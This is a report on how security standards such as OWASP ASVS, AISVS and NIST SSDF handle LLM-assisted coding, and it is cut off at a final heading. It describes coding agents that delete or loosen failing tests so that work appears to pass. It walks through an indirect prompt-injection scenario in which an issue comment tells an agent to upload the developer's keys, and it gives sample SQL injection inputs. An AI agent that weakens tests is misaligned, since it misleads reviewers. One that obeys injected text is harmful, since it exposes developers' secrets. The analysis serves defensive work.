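# Security testing standards and the vulnerabilities of LLM-assisted software development

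## How security testing standards work and what coding with LLMs changes

A security testing standard is a published document that sets out which security properties to check in software, or in how a team develops it, and sometimes how to check them. Developers consult these standards while they write code, auditors and hired testers judge finished code against them, and buyers put them into contracts. Most were written when people typed their code themselves, but many programmers now use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this report, a *coding tool* is any LLM product that writes, changes or reviews code, and *generated code* is code that an LLM writes, even if a person later edits it.

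Much of the older material still applies, because an LLM can write the same flaws that people write, and a tester can look for them in the same way. But LLMs have also changed the development environment. A program that reads text from strangers may now have permission to run commands on the developer's computer, and testing the finished application does not cover that risk.

### The kinds of document

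People use the word "standard" for documents that vary widely in strictness. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free material on software security. *What's New in ASVS v5* (Yardeni, 2026) sorts OWASP's publications into awareness documents, requirements, testing guides and a few smaller groups, and this division is also useful for documents from other publishers.

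Requirement lists have the strictest format. The best known for web applications is OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). Four project leaders and a working group of eight produced the current version, 5.0.0, released in May 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Each requirement is one checkable statement, usually beginning "Verify that", and is numbered by chapter, section and position. For example, 1.2.5 is the fifth requirement in the section on preventing injection attacks. The standard has three levels, and an application must meet the requirements of its own level and any below it. According to arc42's reference page *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, about 20% of the requirements are at level 1, half at level 2 and the rest at level 3. OWASP cannot require anyone to use the list, but offers it as a measure of application security, guidance for developers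 and wording for contracts.

Test guides describe how to carry out checks, which requirement lists mostly leave open. OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide* (WSTG) contains roughly a hundred tests on subjects from login and session handling to payment functions. The released version is 4.2, and OWASP is developing version 5.0.

Process frameworks concern the organisation that makes the software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). Its practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* presents them as a starting point for planning and explicitly not as a checklist.

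The SSDF also shows how a voluntary text can gain force and lose it again. A presidential order of May 2021 directed NIST to write guidance on the security of the government's software supply chain, and NIST responded with the SSDF, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). In memos of 2022 and 2023, the White House budget office told agencies to collect statements from their vendors that they had followed NIST's guidance. The office withdrew both memos on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the office's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Lipner, who directs the industry group SAFECode, disagrees about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, and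 thinks that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the SSDF anyway. Lipner's main objection to the government's requirement was that it covered only a subset of the SSDF. Agencies may still use the old attestation form, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

Awareness lists are much looser. The OWASP Top 10, now in its 2025 edition, groups the most critical risks to web applications into ten categories, and OWASP describes it as an awareness document. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) notes that the categories have broadened over the years and that OWASP no longer presents the list as testable. A vendor's claim to be "OWASP Top 10 compliant" therefore has no fixed meaning.

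The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of types of software weakness, whereas a CVE is the record of one vulnerability in one product. CWE provides a shared vocabulary, so that a tool's warning and an auditor's finding can refer to the same flaw, but nobody has to comply with it. For example, *Use parameterized queries*, a page by the security vendor Fluid Attacks, maps one coding rule to CWE-89 (SQL injection), the ASVS and requirement 6.2.4 of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard.

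Merchants must follow PCI DSS because their contracts with banks and card companies require it. Certification and accreditation schemes give other documents similar weight. CREST, a membership body for security firms, accredits companies that test applications against the ASVS, and the App Defense Alliance based its assessment of cloud applications on the same standard. OWASP does not accredit any of the organisations it lists as users of the ASVS.

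### One requirement, from wording to verdict

SQL is the language an application uses to query its database. In an SQL injection, a visitor puts SQL into a form or a web address, and the database executes it. To prevent this, level 1 requirement 1.2.4 of ASVS 5.0.0 is for the reviewer to verify that database queries are parameterized or have equivalent protection.

Take a news site that fetches an article by its number. An unsafe version pastes the visitor's input straight into the query:

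`"SELECT title FROM news WHERE id = " + id`

If the visitor sends `10 or 1=1` instead of `10`, the condition is true for every row and the database returns every article. On a login page the same trick can let the visitor in without a password. The safe version has a placeholder:

`"SELECT title FROM news WHERE id = ?"`

Here the application passes the visitor's input to the database separately from the SQL. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that the developer defines all the SQL first and supplies the values later, so the database can always distinguish code from data.

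Testers can check a requirement in several ways. In code review, a person reads the source, sees the plus sign and marks the requirement as failed. Static analysis (SAST) automates part of that reading by searching the source code for flaws without running it, for instance by tracing a visitor's input to a query.

Dynamic testing (DAST) means probing a running application from outside. The WSTG's procedure for SQL injection, which appears in Y-Security's *Testing for SQL Injection* (2026), begins with a list of every input that might end up in a query, including hidden form fields and cookies. The tester then changes one input at a time, usually starting with a single quotation mark. If the site returns a database error about an unclosed quotation mark, the input has reached the query as code, and the application fails the requirement. A generic error page is inconclusive, so the tester then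 sends `10 AND 1=1` and `10 AND 1=2`. If the article appears for `1=1` and disappears for `1=2`, the database has evaluated the tester's condition. Tools can automate much of this. *Practical SQLi Identification*, an older guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, demonstrates two of them, which can also time the server's responses to check whether the database has executed an injected command.

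In penetration testing, specialists attack the application by hand and with tools, and try to get as far as a real intruder would. Dependency scanning checks the external packages that the application imports, comparing their names and versions with databases of known vulnerabilities. It would report an SQL injection flaw only if the flaw was in one of those packages and had already been recorded.

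A fail is easier to establish than a pass, because one quotation mark can prove the flaw, while a clean run shows only that the tester found nothing with the inputs tried. Placeholders cannot stand in for table or column names, so a page that lets visitors choose the sort column needs a fixed list of permitted names. ASVS contributors have drafted a new wording of 1.2.4 that states this explicitly. Automated scanners raise false alarms and struggle with flaws in an application's logic, so *Secure coding for web applications* (Kiashemshaki, Jalili Torkamani and Mahmoudi, 2025) recommends that experts validate the findings. The ASVS working group takes the related view that penetration testers should also look at the code.

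These steps and requirement 1.2.4 apply in the same way whether a person or an LLM wrote the code. The steps assume that the tester can examine the code or a running application after the code is written.

### From a request to merged code

A *coding agent* is a coding tool that also reads files, runs commands, installs packages and proposes or commits changes. Suppose a reader of the news site reports on the project's public issue tracker that articles appear in the wrong order, and a developer asks an agent to fix the issue.

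The agent first reads the rules file, a project file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that gives it instructions in every session. It then reads the issue and any comments strangers have left on it, followed by the source files and documentation that seem relevant. *Repository content* means everything an agent may read while it works on a project, including logs and the release notes of dependencies. Some agents also fetch web pages, and others connect to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. The descriptions of those tools also become part of the model's input. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* treats all of these as places where an attacker could leave instructions.

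Then the agent edits the sorting code, perhaps installs a package, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Installing a package can alone run someone else's code, because packages may include scripts that run on installation. The agent does all this with the developer's permissions unless the developer has restricted it. It can open the files that hold passwords and access keys, send data over the network and change the scripts that build the application. Agents can ask for approval before they run a command, but according to OWASP, many developers switch on an auto-accept mode that skips this step.

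Once the tests pass, the agent uploads its work and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. A second agent may then run on the build server, the machine that tests and releases the software, to review the pull request. It reads the title, description, comments and changed lines. In a public project, an outsider can open a pull request and write all of these, while the reviewing agent may have access to the organisation's secrets and permission to alter the repository.

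A human reviewer, if there is one, checks the change last. Agents routinely edit files that the request did not mention, such as build settings or the list of exact package versions, and reviewers focused on the requested change tend to miss the other edits. OWASP's volunteers consider this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work. After approval, the change becomes part of the news site, and the usual product tests can begin.

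### Flaws in the product and attacks on the workplace

The finished site could meet requirement 1.2.4 and every other requirement about its code even if an attacker had copied the developer's keys while the agent was working. An agent in a sealed-off environment can still write the plus sign that violates requirement 1.2.4. A flaw in the product endangers the people who run and use the application, while an attack on the development environment endangers the developer first and then everything the developer can publish, which may include a backdoor in the product.

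NIST's SSDF has one group of practices for protecting software from tampering and a separate group for producing well-secured software. Yardeni explains that the ASVS working group dropped architectural requirements from version 5 to concentrate on properties of the application itself.

Five classes of vulnerability matter most when developers work with LLMs:

- An LLM can write code that works and is insecure. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, in *Insecure by design*, print a file-upload function from ChatGPT that runs correctly and also lets a user overwrite other files.
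- An LLM can recommend invented or outdated dependencies. An invented package is one that the model names although it does not exist; an attacker who registers the name can then supply malicious code to anyone who follows the advice. An outdated package is real, but has vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training.
- Repository content can carry injected instructions. Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text arrives in material that someone asked the model to read. An LLM has no counterpart to the placeholder in an SQL query, since instructions and data reach it as one stream of text.
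- Agents often have excessive permissions, on workstations and on build servers. A review bot that only needs to read code but holds the deployment keys turns one successful injection into control over releases.
- An agent can weaken the tests. It may delete a failing test, loosen what the test checks, or write a new one that confirms the faulty behaviour, and the reviewer then sees a clean result that is no independent evidence of security.

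Insecure generated code and outdated packages end up in the product, where code review and scanners can examine them. Injected instructions and excessive permissions affect the development environment and may leave no trace in the code that ships. An invented package can harm the developer's machine when it is installed and the application later. Weakened tests undermine one of the ways a team would notice the other problems.

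Several kinds of evidence bear on these classes, and they do not carry equal weight. The standards establish what an auditor could ask for. Experiments measure how often models write flawed code, how often scanners catch it and how often injections succeed, but under conditions the researchers chose. Incident reports prove that an attack is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is. Studies of published code and surveys of developers are closer to ordinary practice but make it harder to identify causes. Independent audits examine particular coding agents.

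## What the general security testing standards require and leave out

A security testing standard can miss a vulnerability for three reasons. The vulnerable system may be *out of scope*, as a developer's laptop is for a list of web application requirements. A clause may rest on a *broken assumption*, such as that a person wrote the code or that a tool behaves the same way each time it runs. Or the standard may be *silent*, meaning that a general clause covers the case but nobody has explained how it applies to a coding agent, so two auditors can reasonably apply it differently. A scope gap requires another document, a broken assumption requires a rewritten clause, and silence may require only an added example.

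### The ASVS and the testing guide

Yardeni describes the ASVS as a set of requirements that "govern properties of web application and API code". The 17 chapters of version 5.0.0 cover subjects including input validation, authentication, authorisation, cryptography and configuration. Code can be checked for these properties regardless of who or what wrote it, so the requirements apply to generated code without any change.

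Suppose the agent fixes the order of articles on the news site by pasting the sort column's name from the web address into the database query, where a placeholder would not work. The site now violates requirement 1.2.4, and a reviewer can tell without knowing that an agent wrote the line. For the same section of the standard, OWASP's *ASVS Index* points developers to guidance on operating-system commands and LDAP directory queries, which applies equally to code written by an agent.

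What happened to the developer's keys while the agent worked is out of scope. The previous version, 4.0.3, came a little closer to the workplace. It opened with a chapter on architecture, in which OWASP included a section on "Malicious Software Architecture". Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, the draft of NIST's next SSDF, match that section to their own task of protecting source code from unauthorised changes. Chapter 1 of version 5.0.0 is about encoding and sanitization instead. (OWASP has a separate standard for AI systems, the AISVS.)

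The draft SSDF still refers to version 4.0.3 of the OWASP ASVS throughout, although OWASP had released version 5.0.0 seven months earlier. For checks on third-party components, the draft cites section 14.2, but in version 5.0.0 that section is part of a chapter on data protection.

The old section 14.2 also contains a sensible requirement that can let an invented package through. From level 2 upwards, components must come from "pre-defined, trusted and continually maintained repositories", as quoted on the page *Dependency*. If a team counts a large public registry as trusted, a package that an attacker registered there yesterday meets the requirement, because it applies to where a package comes from. A team that keeps its own list of approved packages could cite the same wording and would be much safer.

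OWASP's testing guide, the WSTG, has the same strength and limit as the ASVS. The contents list in OWASP's *Web Application Security Testing* includes tests of browser storage, web messaging and GraphQL, a language for querying an application's data. Each test targets the web application and works just as well if an LLM wrote it. Even the comparison of `10 AND 1=1` with `10 AND 1=2`, which depends on the site treating identical requests identically, remains valid. An LLM may write different code each time it receives the same request, but the finished code runs like any other program. Repeatability becomes a problem only when testing the coding tool itself, and the WSTG has no procedure for that.

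### The SSDF and its draft revision

The SSDF is the most promising of the general standards for the development environment, because it covers how an organisation makes software. The current final version, NIST's *SSDF Version 1.1*, dates from February 2022, almost ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. NIST published the draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. NIST slides give 31 March 2026 as the target for the final text, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as final.

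The draft's table of practices doesn't mention AI, LLMs or coding assistants, and its list of abbreviations has no entry for AI. A June 2025 executive order had called for an update on the secure and reliable development and delivery of software, and Booth and colleagues responded by adding two practices. PO.6 is a plan for continually improving security processes, and PS.4 covers software updates, with staged releases and a way to roll back a bad one. The change log also lists new examples on input formats, default passwords and changes in the ownership of third-party libraries. Booth and colleagues ask reviewers whether other modifications are necessary, so commenters could raise coding tools.

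The omission does not have to be an oversight. Booth and colleagues deliberately describe outcomes and leave the choice of tools and techniques to the organisation. They present this generality as an advantage, because the same practices then suit any technology, programming language or development environment. Their examples are optional, so the lack of an example about agents does not exempt agents from anything. Several tasks apply to them already:

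| Task in the draft | What it covers | What it leaves open for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| PO.3.2 | Assessing each tool's security, monitoring its logs for anomalies, verifying its integrity and origin | An agent that follows an injected instruction is still the genuine, unaltered product |
| PO.5.2 | Hardening developers' machines and giving users and services the least privilege they need | Whether an agent may inherit everything its developer can do |
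| PO.6.1 | Improving the environment as new threats and tools arrive, for example by scanning suppliers' artifacts for malicious content | A stranger's comment on an issue does not come from a supplier |
| PS.1.1 | Limiting access to code to authorised people, tools and services, and tracing each change to an account | If the agent commits under the developer's account, the record names only the developer |
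| PW.4.1, PW.4.4 | Choosing well-secured components and checking them for known vulnerabilities, valid signatures and new owners | A newly registered package has no known vulnerabilities, and its signature may be valid |
| PW.8.2 | Designing and running tests, including tests for vulnerabilities reported earlier | Who may delete or loosen a test |

If a review bot that only needs to read code holds the deployment keys, a determined auditor could cite PO.5.1 and PS.1.1 as ample grounds for a finding. PO.5.1 covers separating and protecting every environment involved in development, and its examples include monitoring all use of privileged access. But neither task mentions review bots, so an auditor who has never considered them could check the network and the staff accounts and find nothing wrong.

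The assumption that a person writes the code is harder to resolve by interpreting the text broadly. PO.2.2 covers training for "all personnel with responsibilities that contribute to secure development" and periodic reviews of their proficiency. A company can give this training to the developer who supervises an agent, but not to the agent itself. One example under PW.5.1 is to have developers review their own code, in addition to review by other people or tools. This is useful advice about generated code if the developer is the person who requested it, but if the agent counts as the developer, the self-review is only the agent checking its own output.

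PW.7.1 contains a bigger loophole. Booth and colleagues define code review as a person looking directly at the code, and code analysis as the use of tools to find issues, possibly "in a fully automated way". The organisation decides whether to use one or both. A company could therefore have one LLM write a change and another analyse it, with no person writing or reading the code, and still follow the task as written. Relying on analysis alone to save money was a modest concession when a person wrote the code and the tools checked it against fixed rules.

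Under PO.5.1, Booth and colleagues suggest minimising direct human access to systems such as build services, which makes sense when people are the most likely source of mistakes and intrusions. Using an agent on a build server fully satisfies this advice, but the agent can still follow instructions injected by an outsider.

Many of these practices assume that automation makes security work more reproducible, which is one reason Booth and colleagues give for using it. The code-analysis vendor Sonar disputes this for AI. It argues in *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* that the framework assumes deterministic tools, amounts of code that people can handle, and developers who can learn secure coding, and that AI breaks all three assumptions. Sonar sells tools for checking large amounts of code, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. The draft's wording supports the diagnosis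 on training and, to a lesser extent, on reproducibility. The point about volume is weaker as a criticism of the text, because the SSDF doesn't limit how much code a team may produce and explicitly encourages automated checks.

### SP 800-218A and the broader frameworks

NIST published an SSDF document about AI, SP 800-218A, in July 2024. It is a community profile, meaning a version of the SSDF with additions for one use. According to the reference page *NIST SP 800-218A*, NIST wrote it in response to an October 2023 presidential order to cover generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", roughly the most powerful general-purpose models.

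NIST describes the additions in its SSDF profile as specific to the development of AI models, although the title could suggest that the profile also covers a software company's use of coding tools. The profile best suits a company that trains a coding model. A company whose programmers only use the model has no training process to secure. The profile is relevant to it mainly as a customer, because NIST suggests that buyers use the SSDF's vocabulary when they question suppliers. Even if the supplier answers well, the customer still has to decide which files and keys its own agents can access. Developers who use coding tools are therefore left with the general SSDF, which contains nothing specific about those tools. NIST is also working on control overlays for AI systems.

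The certificates and audit reports that business customers commonly request are even more general. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, deals with an organisation's controls, including control 8.28 on secure coding. Fluid Attacks' *Declare dependencies explicitly* maps a narrow rule about listing an application's packages to this control, which suggests how broad the control is. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls against general criteria. The provider describes its own controls, so the report may contain little about coding agents if the provider has not thought about them. Both frameworks can cover generated code and coding agents, but the detail has to come from the company or from an auditor who asks about them.

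The payment-card industry also has a standard for the development process, the Secure Software Lifecycle standard. Booth and colleagues list the parts of its 2021 version that correspond to each SSDF task. They list matches for protecting code, verifying third-party components, reviewing and testing code, and documenting the security requirements of development infrastructure, but none for operating tools (PO.3.2) or securing development environments (PO.5.1 and PO.5.2). They list no match in the ASVS for PO.5.1 or PO.5.2 either. A missing match suggests a gap in a standard but doesn't prove one, because NIST's staff may have chosen their references selectively.

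This analysis is based on the text of the standards, and practice can be stricter or looser than the text. An experienced auditor may already ask to see the permissions of every coding agent, even though no clause mentions agents. A company may also have a policy for each SSDF task and ignore it. In Stack Overflow's interview *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era*, Tanya Janca, a security trainer and lead author of the OWASP Top 10, says that at almost every company she visits, nobody raises a hand when asked about previous training in secure coding, which PO.2.2 has covered for years. Her experience is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because companies that book a trainer are probably the ones that need one, but it is a reason not to assume that companies do what a clause says.

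### Why the Top 10 left AI-generated code outside the ten

The OWASP Top 10:2025 lists "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code ('Vibe Coding')" as entry X03. Vibe coding is the habit of accepting an LLM's code with little or no reading. The entry appears after the ten categories, in a section called "next steps", together with lack of application resilience and memory management failures.

In *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, Janca explained the placement. The team had no data showing that AI-generated code is significantly riskier than human-written code, but it added X03 based on community feedback and professional experience. Janca advises developers to read and fully understand generated code before committing it.

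Aram Hovsepyan, a contributor to OWASP, says the list is based on data from nearly 3 million applications from a dozen organisations, plus a survey of 221 security experts. Janca told Stack Overflow that the data come mostly from penetration testers' anonymised reports and from vendors of static and dynamic testing tools, and that the team groups the findings by CWE. However large the dataset, findings of this kind can show that an application had an injection flaw, but not whether a developer wrote the flaw, an AI assistant produced it, somebody copied it from a forum, or it arrived inside a malicious package.

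Janca would like companies to share reports on their own security incidents, which could show where a flaw originated, but does not expect many to do so. When Janca asked a security conference audience who was having software security incidents, perhaps a third raised their hands. Janca suspects that many of the others have incidents but do not notice them, and so could not report them.

Still, missing data cannot fully explain X03's position. The team expanded the old category on outdated components to cover the entire software supply chain, and Janca admits that the data did not fully support this either. The category was included because the community strongly favoured it, and it now ranks third. Brian Glas, another project leader, credits the expert survey with getting the tenth category, mishandling of exceptional conditions, onto the list. Glas argues that a purely data-driven list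 would only reflect the past. By that reasoning, X03 could also have been included if the experts had supported it strongly enough.

The placement of X03 has a limited effect on testers, because an injection flaw in generated code still belongs to the injection category and a missing permission check still belongs to broken access control. The new supply-chain category may matter more for LLM-assisted development. Janca includes in the supply chain everything that helps to create software, such as the programmer's editor, the build pipeline and the code repository, and describes active attacks on plugins and developers' workstations. A hijacked coding agent fits that description well. But the Top 10 is an awareness list, so developers who read the category learn that their working environment is a target but don't get a requirement they can check it against.

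### The argument that generated code is still just code

Many security professionals would say that the standards need no changes for generated code, and they have a good case. An SQL injection works the same way and needs the same repair wherever the faulty line came from. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* describes CWE entries as patterns that recur across products, and SQL injection has the same CWE number whether a student, a senior engineer or an LLM wrote the query.

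A special rule for generated code could even do harm. The auditor would first have to find out which lines an LLM wrote, and this can't be reliably determined from finished code, especially after a person has edited it. A company could then avoid the stricter rule by claiming that its staff wrote everything, and flaws that people did write would get less attention. It is also doubtful that human-written code deserves more lenient treatment. Janca, who reviews code with developers in training courses, told Stack Overflow that "most code is garbage" from a security perspective.

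This argument holds for insecure generated code. The ASVS and the WSTG already contain suitable requirements and tests, and the SSDF already covers code review and analysis. If LLMs write more flaws than people do, or write them faster than a team can review them, that is a reason to test more often and perhaps to demand a higher ASVS level, but it does not make the requirements wrong. Whether scanners find the flaws in practice is a separate question. The argument also holds for outdated packages, because a dependency scanner checks their versions regardless of who chose them.

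Testing an application does not catch packages that an LLM invented, because the line that imports such a package can be flawless and the package exists by the time anyone runs the tests. The mistake was trusting a name because an LLM had suggested it. It would help to follow Janca's advice on updates, which is to wait until a release is at least seven days old because the community usually catches deliberately malicious releases within that time. The draft SSDF's examples on third-party components include no such waiting period. A wait would stop an attacker who had registered the name the day before, but not one who had registered it months earlier and left the package harmless until someone installed it.

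Testing is even less likely to catch injected instructions, because an attack on the agent may leave no flaw in the finished site for a tester to find. The same applies to excessive permissions, though the SSDF's least-privilege clauses cover them in general terms.

It is safe to ignore who wrote a piece of code only if the writer cannot quietly weaken the tests it has to pass. For software design, Booth and colleagues recommend a review by qualified people who were not involved in the design, by automated processes, or by both. They recommend no comparable separation between whoever writes the code and whoever writes its tests. Under PO.4.2, they do suggest protecting the information that teams collect for security checks against alteration or deletion. But if an agent deletes the failing tests before the run, a complete and accurate record will still show that every remaining test passed.

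## What the AI security standards and official guidance say about coding tools

A coding agent is an AI system, so the newer standards for AI can cover risks that the general ones miss. The most detailed is OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which OWASP modelled on the ASVS. Version 1.0 (2026) has 12 chapters and three levels, and each requirement is one checkable statement, as in the ASVS. For each of the 191 requirements, a research wiki lists the attacks it counters, how an auditor can check it and how mature the checking tools are.

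OWASP cut the text heavily before the release. In the programme of its Vienna conference on 25 June, OWASP (2026) still advertised more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. The requirement numbers also changed. In a draft from about April, 9.4.3 required tamper-evident logs, but in version 1.0, C9.4.3 has the auditor verify that agents' credentials "rotate on a defined schedule". OWASP therefore recommends citing the version along with the number, as in v1.0-C9.4.3.

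The AISVS leaves general application security, including SQL injection, to the ASVS, according to OWASP's preface to a March 2026 draft (*序文*, "Preface", in a partly translated Japanese edition). If an agent pastes a column name into the news site's query, the AISVS applies to the agent, but an auditor still needs ASVS requirement 1.2.4 to fault the query.

Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools, so it covers a team's coding agent. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and there is a good case for including an agent that can access a developer's keys, even if only one person uses it. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard lists developer-assistant workflows among the systems companies should check first. Beard works for LRQA, which sells AI penetration tests and would gain from wide adoption of the standard, but this reading fits OWASP's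 own description of the levels.

Responsibility for each requirement is less clear. In the draft, OWASP assigned every requirement to a developer, a verifier or both. A company that only buys a coding agent controls the laptop, the keys and the choice of MCP servers, while the vendor controls the program that determines when the model may call a tool. An auditor who examines only the company will therefore find several requirements that no one there can answer. OWASP suggests citing individual requirements when evaluating AI vendors, which would at least direct the questions to people who can answer them. Like the ASVS, the AISVS is not binding until a contract, a regulator or a company's own policy refers to it.

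### The agent and MCP requirements applied to one task

The April draft of the agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, has 45 requirements. Its main subjects are largely the same as those Beard lists for the released chapter: limits on runaway execution, human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of tools, agent identity, authorisation while the agent runs, and a way to stop it. The draft is therefore a fair guide to the released chapter's content, but an auditor should take the exact wording from version 1.0.

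Suppose a stranger comments on the news site's issue about article order, instructing any agent that reads the comment to upload the developer's access keys. The developer then asks the agent to fix the issue, and the agent fetches the comment.

Under draft requirement 9.3.3, at level 1, the software around the model must validate a tool's output against "strict schemas and security policies" before the agent reasons with it. A schema describes the permitted format of data. It would stop a tool from returning a paragraph where the agent expected a number, but it would not stop a malicious instruction in a comment, because a comment can be any text. Only a security policy could catch that instruction, and OWASP did not specify in the draft what such a policy should contain.

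The released MCP chapter is more specific. According to Beard, it requires teams to screen MCP tool responses for indirect prompt injection before the text enters the model's context. This covers the issue if the agent fetched it through an MCP server. If the agent opened a poisoned README with its built-in file reader, the auditor has to use the agent chapter or the input validation chapter instead. A screening requirement also has a weakness, because a team can show that it has a filter without showing how many attacks the filter misses.

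If the comment gets through, the next requirements limit what the agent can do. Draft 9.3.1 (level 1) confines each tool to a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the file and network access that the tool needs. The agent cannot read the keys without access to their folder, or upload them without network access. Draft 9.6.1, also at level 1, restricts which tools an agent may call and which values it may pass to them.

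Draft 9.6.4 (level 2) may be the most important for prompt injection. It requires ordinary program code or a policy engine to make every access decision, and the model's output must never override that decision. An injected comment can mislead a model into treating the upload as approved by the developer, but it can't change the result of a check in ordinary code. *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026*, a working paper, criticized the published frameworks because a company could comply with all of them and still rely on guardrails in the prompt, which an injection can bypass. Its comparison did not include the AISVS, and 9.6.4 addresses that criticism for access control.

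Draft requirement 9.4.1, which applies at level 1, the lowest level, requires each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and not reuse its user's credentials. The very common practice of having an agent commit code under the developer's account therefore fails even at that level. The SSDF task on tracing changes to an account leaves this case open.

Draft 9.6.6 (level 2) applies to the review bot that holds deployment keys. When an agent acts for someone, the system must check the agent's permissions and that person's permissions separately, and refuse if either is insufficient. An outsider who opens a pull request has no right to deploy the site, so the bot could not deploy it on the outsider's instructions, whatever keys it held. This works only if the system treats the outsider as the person the bot is acting for. A team that configures the bot to act for the organisation on every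 pull request removes this protection but can still describe its setup as compliant.

Draft 9.2.1, at level 1, blocks privileged or irreversible actions, such as merging and deploying code, until a human approves them. At level 2, the approval request must show the complete change, though nothing in the procedure makes the developer read it. The approval can be used only once, within a limited time, and for exactly that change. If the developer approves the corrected sorting code and the agent then alters the list of package versions, the approval no longer matches and the merge fails.

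The examples of actions that need approval do not include installing a package. An auditor could argue that it should count because installation scripts run immediately, but a team that lets its agent install packages in auto-accept mode could argue that it complies. A malicious installation script would already have run by the time someone approved the merge.

The draft also barely addresses weakened tests. Under 9.7.2, checks after execution confirm that the agent achieved the intended outcome. If the developer told the agent to make the tests pass, deleting the failing test would achieve that outcome. Draft 9.7.3 covers detecting unintended side effects, and a conscientious auditor could apply it to deleted tests, but OWASP did not mention tests there.

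Rules files are covered slightly better. Draft 9.7.5 requires a system to compare prompt templates and agent policies from a remote source with their approved versions when it loads them. This is a level 3 requirement, so most teams would not have to meet it, and it depends on someone having reviewed the approved version properly. If a maintainer merges a pull request without noticing that it adds a bad instruction to AGENTS.md, that version becomes the approved one.

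The rest of the MCP chapter covers the connection between an agent and its tools. Beard's summary includes trusted components, an allow-list of servers, validation of the access token on every request and authorisation for each tool. A developer who adds an MCP server from the web to the editor would normally break the allow-list rule. In one draft, however, that rule applied to servers in production, and a developer's laptop is not production. The same draft had a useful defence against servers that change after approval. The client keeps a fingerprint of each tool's definition, and any change triggers a new approval.

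### The draft appendix on AI-assisted coding

OWASP also drafted controls for teams that write software with AI. They formed Appendix C of the AISVS, "AI-Assisted Secure Coding", available in a partly translated Japanese edition as *付録 C*. The draft has ten groups of three requirements, one for each level:

| Group | Level 1 | What the higher levels add |
|---|---|---|
| AC.1 Workflow | A document describes when and how AI tools write, restructure or review code | Coverage of each development phase; a comparison of flaws in generated code with a human-only baseline |
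| AC.2 Choice of tools | A threat model for each tool covers misuse, data leaks and dependencies | Technical assessment of the tool, repeated after major version changes |
| AC.3 Prompts and context | Written guidance bans secrets and sensitive data from prompts | Automatic removal of sensitive material; encryption and limits on retention |
| AC.4 Checking generated code | A person always reviews it | Scanners on every pull request that block serious findings; tests of security-critical behaviour with many generated inputs |
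| AC.5 Traceability | Logs link prompts and responses to commits | Sources that support a suggestion; reports stored for security reviews |
| AC.6 Feedback | Developers can flag insecure suggestions | Use of the flags to improve the model; regression tests after each round |
| AC.7 Infrastructure and build files | The team identifies and tracks the ones that AI generated | Approval before they run; checks at least as strict as those for application code |
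| AC.8 Limits on agents | Agents cannot approve, merge, sign or deploy what they generated | Restricted identities; separate people or systems for writing, review, approval and deployment |
| AC.9 Provenance at deployment | Generated artifacts carry a record of their origin | The build pipeline checks the record and can reject artifacts without one |
| AC.10 Completeness of provenance | The record names the model, the session and the human involvement | Checks for gaps and contradictions; rejection of incomplete records |

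AC.4.1 would close the SSDF's loophole on code review, because it requires a person to review all generated code even at level 1. AC.8.1 prevents the agent from approving its own work. Its literal wording allows a second agent to approve the first one's work, though AC.4.1 would still require a human review at some point. Full separation of duties begins only at level 3.

AC.1.3 is also valuable outside the company that follows it, because a company at level 3 would have to collect data comparing generated and human-written code in its own projects. The OWASP Top 10 team lacked this kind of data when it placed X03.

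Other parts of Appendix C would be difficult to audit. A developer can satisfy AC.5.2 by presenting "model citations", such as training snippets or documentation, that support a suggestion. LLMs cannot generally identify which training examples led to a given line of code, although they can produce a plausible reference when asked. The provenance groups are similarly difficult to audit. If someone copies a function from a chat window and commits it by hand, it carries no record of its origin and looks like human work, so the pipeline has no basis for rejecting it. Agents that commit directly are easier to cover because the software can attach the record automatically.

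The draft has no requirement about prompt injection through repository content. AC.2.1 lists misuse, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model), data leaks and dependency risks for the threat model. A team could include injection under misuse but doesn't have to. AC.8 would reduce the damage from a hijacked agent by keeping it away from merges and deployments, but it would not stop the agent from reading the developer's keys. The draft covers invented packages only indirectly, under dependency risks in the threat model. No requirement covers who may delete or loosen a test, though a careful human reviewer under AC.4.1 might notice such a change.

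In March 2026 the appendix was one of four that OWASP planned for the standard. None of the 12 chapters of version 1.0 is about coding tools, and whether the appendix survived the later cuts, and in what wording, is unconfirmed. A buyer who wants the rule against agents merging their own work is therefore safer writing its text into the contract than citing "AISVS 1.0", which may not include it. Because the standard is voluntary, including the appendix in the release would not by itself make it binding, but it would give auditors and customers a stable text to refer to.

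### What OWASP's two AI risk lists add

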